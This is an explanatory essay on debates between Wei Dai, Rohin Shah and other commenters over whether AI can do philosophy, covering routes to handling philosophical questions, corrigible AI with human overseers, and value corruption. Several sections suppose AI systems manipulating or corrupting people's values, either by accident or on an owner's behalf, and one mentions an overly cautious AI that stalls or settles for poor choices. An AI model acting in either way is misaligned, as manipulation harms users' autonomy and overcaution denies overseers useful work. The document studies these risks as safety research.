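# Replies by Rohin Shah and others to Wei Dai's concerns about AI and philosophy

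## What Wei Dai argued about philosophy and advanced AI

Most AI safety research is about whether people can build powerful AI systems that do what their makers intend. Since at least 2013, Wei Dai has argued that even if they can, people will still have to decide what is valuable, which beings count morally and how to choose under deep uncertainty. He worries that nobody knows how to answer such questions reliably or how to check an AI's answers. Other researchers have replied that these questions can wait until safe AI is there to help, that AI can learn philosophy from humans, or that AI will get better at philosophy as its general ability grows.

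Dai is a computer engineer with a background in cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he recalls moving from the philosophy of science to probability theory and then to decision theory, each time because he wanted to know where the previous field's methods came from. At about 35 he began asking what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy, and at 45 he found almost nobody else asking it. In June 2026 the research organisation Forethought interviewed him, and one topic was whether people must answer that question before they can trust AI on the long-run future.

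Rohin Shah debated the matter with Dai in February 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He later joined Google DeepMind. Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of new work on AI alignment with his short opinions, and the debate began when he showed Dai the opinion he planned to publish.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. Dai gives an example of why it might matter to an AI. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if nobody plans to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies elsewhere. Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because if the creatures do not matter, the game is wasting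 resources that could have created something of value. A powerful AI could face choices like this on an enormous scale and do great harm by erring in either direction. Whether the creatures matter is a philosophical question, and metaphilosophy studies how anyone could tell a good answer to it from a merely persuasive one.

Dai uses "solving" metaphilosophy to mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. Dai notes in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that a proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument is enough to settle one in philosophy.

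### The argument and the five routes

Dai (2019) made the case in a few paragraphs in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He first wrote them as a comment on someone else's list of arguments for the importance of AI safety, which did not include his.

The first premise is that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right. The second is that these questions are hard for us. It follows that even if everything else about AI goes well, something still has to supply the answers, or keep the important decisions open until somebody has them. Dai could at first think of three ways for that to happen, and other people later suggested two more:

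1. People settle every important philosophical question before they build the AI, and write the answers into it.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that the AI can solve philosophical problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do the philosophy.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection", perhaps with help from AI.
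5. People build corrigible AI, which helps its users and lets them correct it. Some of those users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have worked the answers out.

Given human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating, Dai finds it hard to see how the world could take any of these routes and "not have something go wrong along the way". AI developers therefore have less room for error than it seems, though he does not claim that they will fail.

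In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), where routes 1 to 3 first appear, Dai argued that an AI that shapes the whole future would need all the major areas of philosophy. It would have to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about. That requires moral philosophy, which in turn depends on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. The AI would also need sound decision theory and epistemology, or it might keep making the same bad choices forever.

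The 2013 post also explains what could go wrong with the first three routes. Route 1 could fail because philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem that the AI might meet until the end of the universe. Dai could name a few, such as how an agent should reason if others can copy it, or what happens to the AI's goals when its understanding of the world changes radically, but he could not say what his list might be missing.

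In 2013 he thought Route 2 was perhaps the most promising, because so few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy that their lack of success was only weak evidence that the task is beyond human ability. But he saw no progress and no clear hint about where to begin, and ten years later he reported that he was not getting far by himself.

Route 3 treats the philosopher's mind as a black box. The builders use it without understanding what it does, which makes it hard to test or debug. Some designs of this type, including one by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, seem to require that the AI become superhumanly powerful before it can solve its philosophical problems. Nobody could then safely test the philosophical part in advance, and it is unclear what would stop the AI from causing a disaster before it solved those problems. A system that learns from examples has the further problem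 that philosophers leave much of their reasoning unwritten.

The last two routes came later, and Dai says they made him slightly more optimistic. He believes he took the idea of a reflection lasting thousands or millions of years from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, and he thinks it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years. The difference hardly matters for strategy, because even a century-long halt would require everyone who has the technology to hold back while rivals could gain by continuing. The competitive pressures and coordination problems in Dai's conclusion are most serious here.

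Route 5, which Shah tentatively favoured, requires less from the world's governments, but it works only if enough users care about philosophy, the AIs protect them, and ignorance doesn't lead to catastrophe in the meantime. Dai's main doubt is whether the AIs would protect their users, since an AI can be entirely obedient and still leave its user with worse values.

A commenter with the username Shmi objected that people who claim there are only so many ways for something to happen, outside a mathematical proof, usually lack imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the ways he and others could think of, and asked whether the apparent difficulty of every plausible approach was useful evidence that the problem was hard. Shmi agreed that it was some evidence, and gave the example of physicists who had succeeded with other forces and expected to quantize gravity too, but had made very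 little progress half a century later. As a counterexample, Shmi cited quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, which contains a mathematical flaw that led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. It still became the most precise theory in physics, even though the flaw was never fixed. Shmi suggested that AI alignment might likewise make adequate progress with its philosophical foundations unfinished.

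That is a fair warning against assuming that every unresolved foundational problem is fatal. But philosophy is in a worse position than physics. Physicists could trust a theory with a hole in it because experiments gave them an independent check on its answers, whereas no one has an experiment that would reveal whether the creatures in the game matter.

### Why people may not be safe judges

The doubt about route 5 rests on what Dai calls human safety problems. He described them in two December 2018 posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

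Machine-learning systems often fail under distributional shift, when they meet situations unlike those they were trained on. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs found or designed to cause errors. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People's moral sense developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their moral judgements may be close to random. He had once thought of human errors as similar to software bugs that appear in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to a more pessimistic view, that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations and badly outside it.

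One reader noted that an image classifier is wrong when it calls a cat a dog, and asked what a person's values could be wrong about if those values are themselves the standard. Dai admitted that he had no formal account. His intuition was that when a value system returns noise in strange situations, nobody should treat the noise as what the person really wants and set an AI to maximize it.

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, since people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But he doubted that this safeguard would hold against a much stronger persuader, and cited cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where human persuaders had already overcome it. Shah came to think that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist,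 but still noted that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the one they evolved in. Both had only examples to go on, so they did not settle how large the problem is.

If Dai is even partly right, people risk two kinds of value corruption, meaning changes in their values that they would reject on careful reflection.

In one scenario, helpful AI corrupts its users by accident. It might give people so much power so fast that their moral development cannot keep up. It might also offer pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist, much as video games and social media do now, but stronger. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what a person most wants searches for whatever draws the strongest response, which is also how one would search for adversarial examples. A user might even ask for moral arguments and receive some that are wrong but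 overwhelmingly convincing. Dai concedes that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he argues that AI would by default create them faster than people learn to handle them. If the AI cannot consult its user without risking influence, a very cautious system may be paralysed or settle for poor choices that merely seem safe, and a less cautious one may do the damage it is trying to avoid.

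In the other, people use AI to corrupt one another on purpose. In a world of many AIs with different owners, each owner gains by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction, even when the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai expects attack to be easier than defence. An AI learning to manipulate someone can measure its success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values or begun to act on them. An AI learning to protect someone has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would also end the person's moral growth. People who are unsure of their values are most vulnerable, because they still hope to learn and so can't have an AI block every message that might change their minds, as a zealot could.

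### The hybrid approach

Dai proposed a technical way to recover from such damage, which he called a hybrid approach and counted as a form of route 3. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to whatever idealized humans would come to value after full reflection. An idealized human could be, for example, a detailed computer emulation of a person's brain, living with other emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, protected from strange situations and outside manipulators.

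Running the emulations takes too much computing power to be practical, so the designers give the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve its ultimate goal by learning from the real people around it. The hybrid AI listens to these people only as a means to that goal. If their values become corrupted, it may one day be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out afresh what the idealized humans would want. An AI whose ultimate goal is to satisfy its actual users has no other standard to use if that happens.

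Shah first objected that he would often trust real people facing a situation over idealized people who had to reason about it from a sheltered position. He dropped the objection when another commenter explained that idealized humans could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement, once they were ready for it. Another difficulty is that an idealized human might conclude that it is probably living in a simulation and act differently as a result, or might look after its own interests instead of those of the real person it represents. The proposal also depends on the AI becoming powerful enough to do without its corrupted teachers, and Dai says only that it has a chance of doing so.

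### How much philosophy does a good future need?

All of this assumes that philosophical questions must be answered to a high standard, and William_S, a commenter on the February 2019 post, asked whether they must. He suggested that answering every question well enough to produce the best possible future might be very hard or impossible, but that answering them well enough for "a pretty good future", one that also avoids the really bad outcomes, might be fairly easy. The argument seemed to him to assume that even the lower standard is hard to meet.

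Dai conceded that there was a significant chance that "we could just get lucky" and that the lower standard would turn out not to be hard. His earlier essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* had raised the possibility that our civilization could influence universes far larger than our own. If that proves impossible or not worth doing, we lose nothing by never solving the philosophical problems it raises. But Dai argued that someone who wants to minimize existential risk should not rely on this kind of luck.

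William_S found the position more sensible in that light. To him, a pretty good future meant something like human descendants living happy lives, even if they missed the larger opportunities in Dai's essay. So he agreed that more work on philosophy was worthwhile because a great deal of value might otherwise be lost, but not that even a decent future was doomed without major progress. Dai answered by pointing again to the two kinds of value corruption, which could spoil even a modest future. He did not see many ways to deal with them besides a lot more philosophical progress.

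## The reply that safe AI lets people settle philosophy later

Shah agreed that Dai had found a real problem, but mainly disagreed about when people have to solve it. If people can first build helpful AI that accepts correction, they may be able to do the philosophy afterwards with its help.

### Shah's first response

In the Alignment Newsletter of 17 December 2018, Shah summarized Dai's two posts on human safety problems. He illustrated accidental value corruption with a paradise in which everyone constantly takes recreational drugs that have no side effects. They would probably never check whether this was the life they wanted. As Shah summarized the lesson, AI should help people work out what they care about before they change their world irreversibly, so it should advance their philosophical abilities faster than their technology.

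Shah agreed that the problems were real and neglected, and disagreed only about how to solve them. He doubted that anyone could build a safe AI that did not rely on humans to make philosophical progress, because it would have to outdo thousands of years of human work on its first attempt, without human feedback. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise the AI to be more cautious over long periods and more humble about their moral views. One reason he gave for this hope was that such training would make the technical problem much easier, but that is not a reason to expect the training to work.

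He saw deliberate value corruption as one example of a broader danger, that powerful AI systems with different owners might compete and do great harm, much as nuclear-armed states might. He did not see why Dai singled out people's values. He would rather avoid such competition altogether, though he admitted this seemed very hard.

Dai objected in the comments that he had already answered the question about values. Shah had not reached that answer before the issue went out. Dai guessed that most subscribers were not following the discussion and asked Shah to tell them about it. Shah did so in the Alignment Newsletter of 25 December.

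Dai answered that superintelligent AIs might be very good at cooperating, which would prevent most of the harm from competition. But the terms of any deal would depend on how much power each side had beforehand. Since people with simple, fixed values are easier to defend against manipulation than people with moral doubts, even a peaceful settlement could favour the simpler values. Shah wrote that this seemed plausible but he was not confident either way.

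### Careful overseers and corrupted values

In February 2019 Shah posted his planned newsletter opinion under Dai's list of five routes. He was most optimistic that route 5, which relies on corrigible AI, would "just work", meaning that researchers would solve alignment and enough overseers would care about the philosophical questions to get them answered. An overseer is the person or group whose instructions and corrections an AI follows, not an end user who buys its services. Shah added that he was very uncertain, because he had not thought about it enough and it seemed to be a question about humans rather than AI.

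Dai replied that overseers who care about philosophy would not be enough. Route 5 must also prevent both accidental and deliberate value corruption, and he had not seen a plausible way to do that without solving hard philosophical problems.

Shah expected careful overseers to foresee the danger of accidental corruption, because many people who care about philosophy already worry about it. The overseers could explain the worry to the AI, and if they were cautious enough, a corrigible AI would take care not to corrupt them. He thought the AI might fail at this, but that failure was unlikely. He also wanted people to think about how to ensure that overseers would have these qualities.

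Dai asked why the overseers' caution would matter if the AI had to please its users instead. Companies compete for users, so an AI will probably have to do what they want, and then the users must be careful too. A few dominant companies might agree to withhold risky choices from everyone, but the technology could leak or somebody could reinvent it, and smaller firms would then sell those choices.

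Shah answered that AI sold to end users would obey them, but he hoped most of the power would stay with the overseers. Users could hurt themselves, but broader governance would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. He said he would be quite afraid of letting end users decide democratically how to use powerful AI even if nobody's values had been corrupted, and he assumed Dai would be too.

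Dai had also pointed out that so much power might corrupt the overseers. The cautious choice would be to put nobody in that position, but he did not know how to do that without creating other problems. Shah agreed that corruption was a problem but had no answer to it. His reply is weakest here, because it protects the world from careless users by giving overseers most of the power.

Another difficulty was that asking a question can change the person who has to answer it. In a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI might need to consult its overseer about many things it is unsure of. For example, it might ask whether to pursue some new form of pleasure, and describing the pleasure could be enough to make the overseer want it. Caution does not solve this problem, because the AI may need an answer and have no safe way to ask. More generally, Dai said, people can want to avoid risks without knowing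 how.

Shah replied that such a question would presumably also corrupt the overseer if the overseer thought of it unaided. He suggested that the AI could postpone risky questions while it and the overseer developed a theory of value corruption, then use the theory to decide which questions were safe. People could also study caution itself with the AI's help. He thought the AI was unlikely to do something dangerous while helping.

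This would work if people can postpone the dangerous questions and the AI can help build the theory without asking any of them, but both conditions are uncertain. The theory would also have to explain how a good argument differs from a merely persuasive one, which Dai considers part of metaphilosophy. Shah's solution to the corrupting questions therefore depends on whether a corrigible AI can help with philosophy at all.

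Shah also replied more generally that these dangers exist without AI. If people face unacceptable risks while an AI is learning to reason well about philosophy, he asked, why don't they face similar risks now? Dai's points might mean that humanity was doomed, but Shah did not think they showed that people should put more of their current effort into philosophy. Later in the thread, he said the problem arises mainly because people judge badly in unfamiliar conditions and progress keeps producing such conditions. He suggested that AI speeds this up and makes the problem more urgent.

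Dai found that reasonable and said he would be quite worried even in a world without AI, so the two largely agreed about the cause. Even if a danger predates AI, AI may make it more urgent by greatly reducing the time available to work on it.

### Deliberate corruption

Shah was much less sure about deliberate corruption, and he conceded that corrigible AI with good overseers does not clearly prevent it. He thought it was mainly a problem of incentives rather than a typical case of philosophical difficulty. Researchers could study whether people would have incentives to corrupt one another's values, and how to change those incentives if so. He wondered what a technical solution would even look like, and whether it would mean restraining every AI so that it could never corrupt anyone.

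Dai saw no need to choose between policy and technical work. He favoured two technical approaches. One was to understand philosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other was his hybrid approach, which might let an AI undo the damage later.

### Could a corrigible AI help solve metaphilosophy?

Dai said he had meant his objections as arguments that route 5 was "doomed" and that people should perhaps put more effort into other routes, though he admitted the arguments were not watertight. Shah asked whether the objections counted equally against routes 1 to 3. Dai thought not, because an AI that understood philosophy, or one built on the hybrid approach, might be able to undo its users' corruption once it became powerful enough.

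Shah then asked why the overseer and a corrigible AI could not develop those solutions together. If people can solve metaphilosophy or build a hybrid AI now, doing so should be easier with a capable assistant. Route 5 would then be a way to reach the others later.

Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. The hybrid approach might be more of an engineering task, but it could also contain hard philosophical problems, and Dai wanted people to find out early whether it did. He also thought the approach needed a head start, because an AI that switched to the hybrid design late would probably not reverse earlier corruption.

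Shah could think of two things that Dai's claim about metaphilosophy might mean.

Dai might mean that if metaphilosophy is hard to solve, AI won't be able to help with it. Shah pointed out that how hard metaphilosophy is does not depend on whether anybody works on it now. He said that even if the claim is true, it therefore cannot be an argument for working on metaphilosophy.

Or Dai might mean that if people don't try to solve metaphilosophy now, AI won't be able to help with it later. That would be a reason to start now, but Shah thought it was false and saw no arguments for it. The best he could come up with was that an AI might conclude from people's neglect that they didn't care about metaphilosophy. But people could tell the AI that they did care and had been busy with more urgent problems.

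Shah is right that neglect alone would not make an AI unable to help. But he too quickly dismissed the possibility that metaphilosophy is simply hard. If AI cannot help with it, any progress has to come from human work, so people gain nothing by waiting for AI. That is a reason to start early if human work can make some progress and time is short.

Early work, even if it made only partial progress, might also give overseers some way to check the AI's contribution. Later in the thread, Dai asked how anyone who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI that seemed to help with philosophy was really helping or leading them astray. Shah could reply that overseers might develop the checks with the AI too, but they would then be relying on the AI before they could check it.

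Shah thought the crux was whether a corrigible AI could help with hard philosophical problems, and he asked Dai for arguments that it could not. Dai's reply was mainly about whether AI would widen the gap between technological and philosophical progress. Neither persuaded the other, but they disagreed less in practice than the word "doomed" suggests. Dai did not oppose work on corrigibility. He mainly wanted to avoid statements so favourable to route 5 that they discouraged people from examining the other routes. Shah was not strongly against work on metaphilosophy, and wanted to find out how much of it people needed to do before building powerful AI.

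Shah also removed the optimism about route 5 from his newsletter opinion because he had no good arguments for it, though he told Dai he was still optimistic. One argument he offered was that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than new technology had put people in situations they judged badly. But he immediately added that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we would not see it as corruption.

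In the version in the Alignment Newsletter of 22 February 2019, Shah no longer claimed that route 5 would "just work". He wrote that he did not want to rule out that people with useful AI would naturally solve the philosophical problems before they did anything too extreme or their values were irreversibly corrupted. He leaned towards this view but was still very uncertain. He kept his remark that almost nobody was working on the problem and that it could benefit from more thought.

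### Is the subject urgent, and is it too broad?

In 2023, Dai asked publicly why so few people were interested in metaphilosophy, and some of the answers were about priorities. One commenter, who was building a company, thought metaphilosophy was important but less urgent than government regulation and AI safety, and expected everyone to die without very rapid progress on those two. The commenter added that metaphilosophy had no institutions or funding behind it and sounded strange to outsiders.

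Dai answered that extinction was not the worst possible outcome. From a selfish point of view, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in some narrow technical sense than he was of extinction. He was less sure how the two compared from an impartial point of view. He also thought that studying metaphilosophy was less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI, and that the lack of institutions was an opportunity.

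The commenter respected the wish to avoid doing harm but disagreed about strategy. They thought futures filled with suffering were extremely unlikely, and that the usual way to avoid them would be ordinary humane values and a willingness to settle for "good enough". They also argued that every path to a very good future required humanity to survive the next few years, and that more time would help people improve their philosophy as well as their technical work.

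This is a better argument for postponing philosophy than the hope that things will work out, because a civilization that has died out cannot correct its mistakes. But it supports delaying AI until people have had time to think, whereas in Shah's reply, people build the AI first. Survival alone would also not protect them from the value corruption Dai fears.

Other commenters doubted that metaphilosophy was a single subject to work on. One suspected that "philosophy" is just a name for every area in which people have not yet agreed on what counts as success. On this view, researchers should start with a theory of agents, meaning systems that form beliefs and pursue goals, and then use it to model how an agent reasons about particular philosophical questions. In the meantime, they could judge answers informally by whether they are intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. Anyone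 who tried to solve metaphilosophy first would need some such standard too. Another commenter advised starting with a set of interesting questions and deciding later whether they belonged together.

Another objection was that philosophy is something people do in society, so anyone who understood people and society well enough would understand philosophy too. Dai replied that he mainly wanted to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work, just as decision theory studies how people should choose, not only how they do. He said people often do philosophy badly and fail to recognize good philosophy. He wanted a theory that would let an AI do better and would convince many people to trust the result.

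That explains why Dai wants the theory, but not where to begin. The advice to start with smaller questions is compatible with his aim, and a theory of agents might be the first part of the answer.

### Problems that leaders do not see

By 2025 Dai was having much the same argument with a philosopher who had moved into AI safety. The philosopher agreed that the problems were very important but thought them close to intractable for unaided humans. In this view, future AI assistants could map each question by setting out the possible views, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers filling in a small part of such a map, and their successors cannot fully trust even that part because human philosophers make errors.

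This is a more concrete picture of the help Shah had in mind. Dai saw the advantages, but replied that the number of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially and that nobody knows how many are enough. Philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. AI might also lack the judgement to know which lines of argument are worth pursuing, or write more than any human could read in time. People would then be tempted to let it decide for them.

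The discussion partly inspired Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Company leaders and policymakers can readily understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow the release without a solution. Dai argued that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, because it hastens the arrival of very powerful AI.

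This matters for Shah's reply because people can only postpone a question if they know it exists. An overseer who thinks ethics is already settled has no reason to keep options open or ask the AI for help. Dai therefore suggested that philosophers might start by explaining the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. The philosopher agreed that this would be valuable, mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AI to solve the problems, but he did not expect it to make them slow down.

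Dai was not sure that this could be done in time. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, also from November 2025, he wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making every problem on his list clear to the relevant people. He saw some hope that future AI advisers might understand the problems even if human leaders did not. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai thought that the need for such AI was also still largely unclear to the relevant people.

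## The reply that AI can learn philosophy from human reasoning

When Shah asked why AI would speed up technology more than philosophy, Dai answered that the most obvious way to get philosophy out of machine learning looked risky and that nobody had proposed a better one. This is a version of route 3, in which researchers train a model on existing human philosophy. Unless someone finds a better method, Dai said, people will have to either let technology pull further ahead of philosophy or accept the extra risk of using this one.

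### The case for learning from people

Shah doubted that philosophy would be harder to automate than technology. Engineers and scientists have to try out most of their ideas in the real world, which gives a model very little data to learn from. Philosophers mostly produce text, much of which is already on the internet, so philosophy might be easier to automate. Shah called this a "just-so story" and drew only a very sketchy prediction from it. He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to have much the same mix of abilities as humans.

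A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* made a fuller proposal, in which researchers would build better and better models of human philosophical reasoning. They would test each model against human reasoning it had not seen in training, against the other models, and against real people reasoning in protected conditions. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. The models would not need to give the same answer, as long as most of them judged an answer acceptable and not disastrous to adopt. The commenter thought this might produce something good fairly early, but admitted that this optimism was not well justified and was possibly the result of motivated reasoning.

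Bentham's Bulldog makes a more recent argument for the same hope in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay written during a stay at Forethought. People already know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars which have moved beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with a false appearance of age. Philosophers plausibly know that logical positivism is false, although serious thinkers once believed it. An AI can plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know such things. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a probability of about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate covers several methods besides imitation.

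### A process that never signals that it has finished

Dai sees philosophy as a slow, general-purpose way of dealing with questions that people have no established method for answering. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he compares it to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, stops when it has its answer, but a General Turing Machine can edit its earlier output and never has to stop. It solves a problem if it makes only a finite number of edits and its final output is correct.

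The machine solves the problem if, after some step T, its output is always the right answer. But an observer can't tell from the output whether step T has passed, because even an answer that has stood for a very long time may still change. As an example, one commenter said that philosophers were satisfied for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples.

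Anyone who depended on such a machine would want to learn how it works and copy it or, failing that, protect it. For philosophy, Dai says, protection leads back to familiar ideas such as halting technological progress or his hybrid approach. The other option is to train a model on the machine's visible behavior. Dai objects that part of the machine's internal state may be hidden, and that people who don't understand the machine have no good way to tell whether the model will settle on the same answers.

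Suppose that a process outputs 0 for 1,000 steps, then switches permanently to 1, so its final answer is 1. A learner that has seen only those 1,000 steps concludes that the output is always 0, which fits every observation but is wrong. Held-out data will not reveal the mistake, because a learner trained on 800 of the steps gets a perfect score on the other 200. Other learners will probably reach the same conclusion, because "always 0" fits the data as well as the true rule does and is simpler. If an internal counter triggers the switch, someone who could inspect the counter would see the change coming, but the counter never appears in the output.

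This example is harder than real philosophy, because the first 1,000 steps contain no sign of the switch. Philosophers often publish their reasons for changing their minds, so a model trained on their work can see many past revisions and may learn what prompts them. Human students also learn philosophy without direct access to their teachers' thoughts, but they have the same kind of mind as their teachers and can fill in much of what the books leave out. Nobody knows how far a model can do the same, and a good test score would not be enough to find out.

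### Proposing, judging and changing one's mind

To make the difficulty more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. A philosopher proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and evaluates existing ones. Everything the philosopher has considered so far also updates a hidden state, which changes what they propose next and how they evaluate it. This state might include a sense of which objections are worth pursuing.

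Researchers may think they need only the evaluation part. They could train a model to judge arguments as philosophers do, then use a standard search method to find the arguments it scores highest. Dai gives this some chance of working well. One danger is that a powerful search will find adversarial examples instead of good arguments. Even with precautions against that, Dai does not see how anyone without a deeper understanding of philosophy could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would not lead to disaster in the long run. A model that never updates would keep applying the standards it learned in training, even if philosophers later improved them.

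He also thought that the missing parts would be very hard or impossible for machine learning to capture, because there are few examples from which to learn how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. The first reason looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because language models learn from whole texts and so imitate proposing arguments as well as judging them. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson told Liu, Wen and Ren (2026), in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, that current AI can do quite a good imitation of a moderately competent professional philosopher. But imitating what philosophers do now is little evidence of whether a model would change its views in the right way over centuries of further argument.

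### Can people trust models that agree?

Dai replied to the commenter that people could easily miss an error because they did not know to test for it. Every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems without anyone noticing, because nobody had yet realized that those problems existed.

Agreement among models is good evidence only when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of ten models has a 10% chance of making a certain error. If the chances are independent, all ten will make it in one case in ten billion, but if they would all pick it up from the same human writings, all ten will make it in one case in ten. Models that learn philosophy from human writings are probably closer to the second case, since they learn from much the same books.

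Dai accepted that the proposal could lead to good outcomes but thought it much riskier than either solving metaphilosophy or putting a group of the best AI researchers, philosophers and others in a safe and productive environment. The group could hand work over to other reasoning processes if they chose, but nobody would hurry them. The commenter did not think anyone knew how to specify a reasoning process that was certain to reach the right outcome. Dai replied that he had not worked out the details but that doing so did not seem hugely difficult.

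He seems too confident, because a group of experts can share blind spots, as models can. The group's real advantage is that it has time to keep revising its conclusions before anybody acts on them, whereas the commenter wanted to act once the models had agreed for long enough.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests another way to go beyond imitation. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for reaching unwelcome conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the AIs, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on people being better at recognizing good philosophy than at producing it. For example, many people can see that the work of Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, is very good even though they could not match it.

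Bentham's Bulldog admits the plan might fail. The ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case higher grades would not lead to a single answer. Graders might also, at some level, become unable to recognize work better than their own. On a Forethought podcast, one speaker doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Dai would probably object to the first step, since he thinks people often fail to recognize good philosophy. If he is right, the human graders could pass their mistakes on to every later generation.

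### The dispute over data and ground truth

After Dai pointed him to the argument about copying philosophers' visible behaviour, Shah agreed that "that particular method" of making philosophical progress "is not going to work". But he did not agree that AI would be unable to help with philosophy, and he still saw no good reason to think that AI would help more with technology than with philosophy.

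Dai gave two reasons. He guessed that there are at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical writings, so technology has more text to learn from. More importantly, technology has ground truth, an independent check on whether an answer is right, and philosophy has nothing similar. Experiments and real-world results provide this check, and computer simulations come close. Even occasional tests make machine learning less likely to go "off the rails", so people can push it much harder in technology.

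Shah thought the number of papers showed that people already put more effort into technology, but not that AI would widen the difference. He accepted the point about ground truth for cases where AI works on a problem directly. But he thought there was a strong argument that researchers would have too little data for the direct approach and would need an indirect one, such as iterated amplification. In that method, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI, a new AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Progress in both philosophy and technology would then depend on human reasoning. Shah thought that in this case, the lack of ground truth was a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy but did not show that technology would gain more. He added that this might depend on intuitions that people would find it hard to agree on. He also worried that one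 stage of iterated amplification might also have too little data.

His answer addresses only part of Dai's point. Even if an AI learns all its reasoning from humans, a philosopher who follows its bad advice may never discover the mistake, whereas an engineer eventually will because the machine won't work.

### Is philosophy so different from science?

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to use questions with checkable answers to choose which AI to ask about philosophy. People would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give more weight to intuition, for example, and another to simplicity. People would then ask about philosophy using whichever AI did best in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The plan doesn't require copying philosophers' hidden reasoning, but it works only if the habits that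 succeed in science also succeed in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising plan, but warns that moral questions might require the right starting intuitions, which success in science would not guarantee.

Dai had already written in June 2023 that he would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for science and philosophy. His reasons were that people seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods of the two fields look different, at least on the surface.

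Williamson thinks the difference is much smaller. In Liu and colleagues' interview, he calls philosophy a science in the broad sense of a systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence, like mathematics or history. Experiments don't help it much, but the same is true of mathematics. Philosophers choose the theory that best explains the evidence, which can be ordinary. Anyone who sees that some chairs in a room have four legs and one does not has evidence against a logic that lets people infer "all" from "some". People's starting beliefs may be wrong, but that is also true in physics, where many people have to learn that an object whirled in a circle doesn't keep curving after they let go. Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, adds that much progress in philosophy, as in natural science, comes from building better models rather than discovering new laws.

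The fall of logical positivism is a useful test case. Positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be verified empirically. Critics pointed out that this principle does not meet its own criterion, which looks like a peculiarly philosophical failure. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, argues that the theory had a more serious and more ordinary fault. It required each sentence to have its own standard method of verification, but people can verify "There are black holes" in several ways, and nothing in the language singles one out. The theory failed as an account of everyday and scientific language, much as a scientific theory fails when it does not fit the facts. So philosophers can find errors without experiments, but they found this one using philosophical judgement, which an AI would have to learn.

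*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, applies Williamson's view to AI. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through many small contributions rather than rare strokes of genius, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once. Its author nevertheless thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. About six months earlier, the author had leaned towards Williamson.

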